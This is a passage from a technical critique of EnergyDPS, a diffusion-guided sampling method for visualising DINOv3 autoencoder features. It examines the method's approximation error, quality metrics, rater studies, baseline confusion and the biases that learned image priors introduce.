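4. Run the vision model on x̂₀, and compute how s(x̂₀) would change with each pixel of x_t. This means tracing the gradient back through both the vision model and the diffusion model.
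5. Add a multiple of that gradient: x_{t−1} = x′ + ζ_t β ∂s(x̂₀)/∂x_t.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

The number ζ_t sets the size of the guidance at each step. Scoring the estimate x̂₀ avoids giving the vision model images full of noise, which it never learned to handle. Each run produces a different image because the starting noise and the fresh noise in step 3 vary.

A feature of DINOv3 has a separate activation at each of 16 × 16 positions. Zhou and colleagues combine these into one score by adding 0.3 times the largest activation to 0.7 times the average, with negative activations counted as zero. An activation of 10 at a single position gives a score of 3.03, while 10 at every position gives 10. Images that repeat or extend whatever activates the feature therefore score higher. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found that this score suppressed repetitive textures better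 than the largest activation alone.

They also switch off the guidance at any step where the score exceeds a preset cap, so that a few extreme activations don't dominate. Sampling from the tilted distribution has no such cap, so the scores of their images probably spread less far above the average than those of true tilted samples.

### Why the samples are only approximate

Many clean images could lie behind one noisy image. To sample exactly from the tilted distribution, the guidance would have to follow the gradient of

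log [ average of exp(βs(x₀)) over the clean images x₀ that could lie behind x_t ]

EnergyDPS averages the clean images first and scores the average, using βs(x̂₀) instead. The two can differ greatly. For example, the unit that responds equally to a pattern and to its negative gives a score of t² for an amount t of the pattern. If a noisy image is equally likely to become one with t = 2 or one with t = −2, either outcome would score 4. Their average contains none of the pattern, so both its score and the gradient of t² are zero, and the guidance doesn't push the image towards either outcome.

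When p is a standard Gaussian, we can calculate the error at every step. Let μ be the amount of the pattern in x̂₀, and v the variance that remains in our uncertainty about the true amount. With β = 0.4, the exact expression is, apart from a term that doesn't depend on μ,

0.4μ² / (1 − 0.8v)

and EnergyDPS uses 0.4μ². At the start v is close to 1, so the guidance is about five times too weak. By the time v has fallen to 0.5, the exact guidance is 1.7 times as strong, and the difference vanishes as the image becomes clear. A larger β can't repair this, because one that was right at the start would be far too large at the end. For a unit with a linear score, on the other hand, the two expressions have the same gradient throughout.

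Zhou and colleagues say in their main text that they prove EnergyDPS is a faithful sampler under mild conditions. But their theorem is about a sampler that uses the exact correction, which is unknown in practice. In their appendix, they call EnergyDPS a plug-in approximation to that sampler.

An alternative is to train another network to predict the correction. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this, and its guidance model for 256 × 256 images took 500,000 training steps. It used three separate guidance models to steer images towards red, green or blue. An autoencoder can have thousands of features, and each would need its own network, perhaps a separate one for every value of β. Zhou and colleagues reasonably judge that this would take too much computation and accept the approximation.

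### The comparison on four clusters

Zhou and colleagues first used the four clusters of points from their study of thresholds to compare ways of obtaining images. They adjusted every method until its points had an average score of 5, 6 or 7, blurred each set of points into a smooth density, and measured the KL divergence from p. They blurred the points because a finite set has an infinite divergence. EnergyDPS came closest to p at all three scores, ahead of both choosing the top-scoring points and optimising with a regulariser.

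The result says little about optimisation in general, because of the regulariser they chose:

R(x) = −(vertical coordinate of x)

Subtracting λR rewards a point for lying further up, regardless of where p has its mass, and the reward keeps growing above the upper clusters, which are centred at a height of 2. Practical regularisers are crude, but researchers choose them to reflect some property of photographs. EnergyDPS used the exact gradient of log density at every noise level, which we can compute for clusters like these but not for photographs. The experiment confirms that a bad prior gives unrepresentative results and that the sampler can work when the prior is right.

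### Results on 100 features

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues trained their autoencoder variant on activations from a middle layer of DINOv3 for a million ImageNet images. They picked 100 features at random from those with high activations and adjusted each method so that its images scored about the same as the four top ImageNet photographs. The diffusion model behind EnergyDPS was also trained on ImageNet, whereas DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5.

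QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of how good an image looks, and higher values are better. The times are for one image on an H100 GPU.

| Method | Average score | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 96 |

EnergyDPS has the highest value on both measures, though its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is tiny. The paper's text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM as comparable to MACO's, which doesn't match these figures. In an earlier layer, EnergyDPS scored 0.719 on QualiCLIP and MACO scored 0.444, but in a later layer the two were nearly equal, at 0.428 and 0.427. EnergyDPS was well ahead of MACO on NRQM in both layers.

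Neither measure takes the unit into account. An attractive photograph of something unrelated would score well on both, and so would samples from the diffusion model without guidance. Fel and colleagues similarly excluded every method with a learned image prior from their 2023 comparison, because such a prior forces images towards natural ones and so "inevitably" improves measures of realism. The figures therefore show that EnergyDPS produces better-looking images at about the same activation. That is a real achievement, since high activation and natural appearance usually conflict, but it doesn't show whether the images explain the features better.

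Sampling at 96 seconds per image is practical for a few features, but the four images Zhou and colleagues show for each feature may be too few. If a tenth of the images in the tilted distribution show a second kind of thing that activates the feature, four draws would miss it 66% of the time. Twenty draws would reduce that to 12% but take 32 minutes.

Searching ImageNet for top-scoring photographs is far slower, at 4,252 seconds per image, if each image requires its own complete scan of the dataset. But a single scan can record the activations of every feature at once, so the time per photograph falls as researchers study more features. Finding four photographs for each of 100 features would take about 11 seconds per photograph.

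### What the raters saw

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small study in which four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a version of Gemini, rated the images. For each feature and method, a rater saw a grid of four images, with the method's name hidden, and described what the images had in common. The rater then scored the grid from 1 (no visible shared concept, or uninformative images) to 4 (a very clear shared concept).

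| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Average of the four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Human average in the paper's main table | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The human averages in the main table don't match the individual raters' figures in the appendix. They are close to the averages for the first three raters alone, so the main table may predate the fourth rater. The difference reverses the order of MACO and DiffExplainer, but EnergyDPS comes first either way, as it did for every rater.

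The size of EnergyDPS's lead over MACO is much less certain. Person 3 gave almost every MACO grid the lowest mark and preferred EnergyDPS by 2.55 points. The other three people preferred it by 0.13, 0.34 and 0.42 points. The average lead is 0.86 points across all four people, but 0.30 without Person 3.

Raters may have been able to tell the methods apart even with the names hidden, because images from a diffusion model look quite different from optimised ones. They also rated whether the images were informative to look at, which again favours realism. Their descriptions agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods. This agreement shows that people recognised the same thing in the images, but not that the feature responds to it, since a generator that drew a dog every time would get clear and consistent descriptions for any feature.

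The rating study did not include top-scoring photographs, which were the best guide in most of the earlier experiments with people. Participants also did not have to predict how a feature would respond to a new image, which would have tested understanding more directly.

A further comparison suggests that the clarity comes partly from the features. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to make grids for 100 autoencoder features and 100 single neurons, and had GPT-5.4 rate them. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24, and 74% of the features but 28% of the neurons passed a threshold of 2.5. Both sets of grids used the same diffusion model, so it evidently doesn't produce a clear shared subject for every unit. We would also expect this result if single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but it relies on one AI rater.

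### Which method was the baseline?

MACO stands for "magnitude constrained optimization". The published method changes only the phases of an image's waves and holds their magnitudes at the average for photographs. Zhou and colleagues expand the name in their appendix as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization". They describe the method as optimising pixels directly while keeping the score stable under simple transformations, and they don't mention phases or magnitudes.

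This may be a mistake in the description, and the experiment may have used the published code. But Zhou and colleagues also report that the optimised images often had high-frequency artefacts, which is surprising for a method that fixes the strength of every frequency at a natural level. If the baseline actually optimised pixels, EnergyDPS beat an older and weaker kind of method than the baseline's name suggests.

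Even with the right baseline, EnergyDPS's advantage could come from either of two changes. It replaces a simple rule with a learned model of photographs, and it replaces optimisation with sampling. A single diffusion model could help separate the effects of these changes, because it could supply both random samples and high-density images with the same score. Karczewski and colleagues' method of leaving out the fresh noise might be a starting point for finding the high-density images.

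### What the diffusion model contributes

Replacing a hand-made regulariser with a diffusion model changes the source of the artefacts but doesn't remove them. The model learns a distribution of images from its training data, and that distribution affects every sample.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Using it to explain the same DINOv3 features lowered QualiCLIP from 0.579 to 0.479, while NRQM hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. The faces-only version still scored better on both measures than the optimised images from MACO, even though a model trained only on faces is a poor source of images for explaining features of a general vision model.

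In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second objective to the guidance, which rewarded agreement with a written description of a great white shark, as judged by CLIP. As this agreement rose from 4.2 to 40.8, the subject of the images changed completely, but the score of the DINOv3 feature stayed between about 16.1 and 17.7. They therefore warn against mixing a unit's score with an outside goal.

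The experiment is also evidence about priors. If f(x) measures agreement with the description and η is its weight, the combined target is proportional to

p(x) exp(ηf(x)) × exp(βs(x))

The first two factors together form a different prior that favours sharks. Changing the prior therefore changed what the images showed, even though the unit was the same and its activation was nearly the same. A score of 16 or 17 evidently leaves much of an image's content undetermined, and the researcher's choice of prior determines the rest.

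Some of the score may even come from patterns too faint to see. EnergyDPS follows the gradients of the same kind of network that produces illegible noise in an unrestricted search. Denoising should remove much of this noise, but the method adds its last gradient after the final denoising step. Zhou and colleagues found that they could pull samples steadily towards a chosen reference picture while the feature's score stayed about the same. Perhaps the reference picture already contained something the feature responds to, or perhaps small changes to the pixels maintained the score. Slightly blurring the finished images and measuring the score again would help distinguish these explanations. If the score fell sharply, the visible subject would not explain it well.

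Zhou and colleagues also measured how far guidance moves the samples from those the diffusion model produces without it. They used the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares two sets of images using another network's features. For one feature, they compared sets of 2,000 images.

| Images compared with an unguided set | Average score | KID |
|---|---|---|
| A second unguided set | 0.001 | 0.32 |
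| EnergyDPS, weak guidance | 6.17 | 29.70 |
| EnergyDPS, medium guidance | 10.28 | 49.47 |
| EnergyDPS, strong guidance | 16.17 | 64.66 |

Some increase in distance is unavoidable, because images that activate a rare feature can't be ordinary in every respect. Zhou and colleagues say that the increase fits their theory. But the theory requires the smallest departure from p that reaches a given average activation, and nobody knows how large the distance would be for exact tilted samples. The figures would look much the same if the guidance had pushed the images further than necessary. Zhou and colleagues also give no figure for photographs that score about 16, which would have given some idea of the distance to expect from natural images with that activation.

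### What a learned prior can hide

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can also leave out things the model responds to. This would happen even with a perfect sampler, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

Suppose a unit gives a score of 16 to wheels and 20 to a fine dotted pattern. One natural image in a million contains a wheel, but only one in 10³⁰ contains the pattern. With β = 1, tilting multiplies the pattern's probability relative to the wheel's by e⁴, or about 55. The pattern was 10²⁴ times rarer to begin with, so sampling would almost never produce it. The two would be equally common only at a β of about 14. An unrestricted search for the highest score would lead to the pattern, however rare it is.

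If the dotted pattern never occurs in photographs, an account of how the unit responds to photographs can leave it out and still be accurate. But the omission would be serious for someone who wanted to know how the model might fail on unusual or manipulated images.

Patterns that occur in photographs but are too faint to see are a harder problem. Ilyas and colleagues found that a network can use such patterns to classify ordinary photographs correctly. Exact tilted samples would contain them, but perhaps barely more strongly than photographs do, so a viewer would see only the recognisable content. A real diffusion model might weaken them further, because every denoising step moves the image towards what the model has learned to generate. Optimisation can make these patterns visible by exaggerating them, but it also exaggerates accidental patterns.

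Some researchers accept illegible images for this reason. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, a study of models that predict brain activity, optimised images without a regulariser because natural-looking ones "may not be truly faithful to the model". Its search could find patterns that a diffusion model would suppress, but it could also find patterns that exploit accidental features of the network.

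Comparing images made with several priors can show what each prior added while keeping the images legible. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes such an experiment with macaques. The firing rate of the same neuron, or small group of neurons, guided two searches at once, each using a different image generator, and the monkeys saw images from both searches in random order. Content that appears in both searches is less likely to result from one generator's bias, though two generators trained on similar photographs could share a bias. Zhou and colleagues already have samples from an ImageNet prior and a faces-only prior for the same features. They compare the quality of the two sets, but comparing their content would reveal more about the features.
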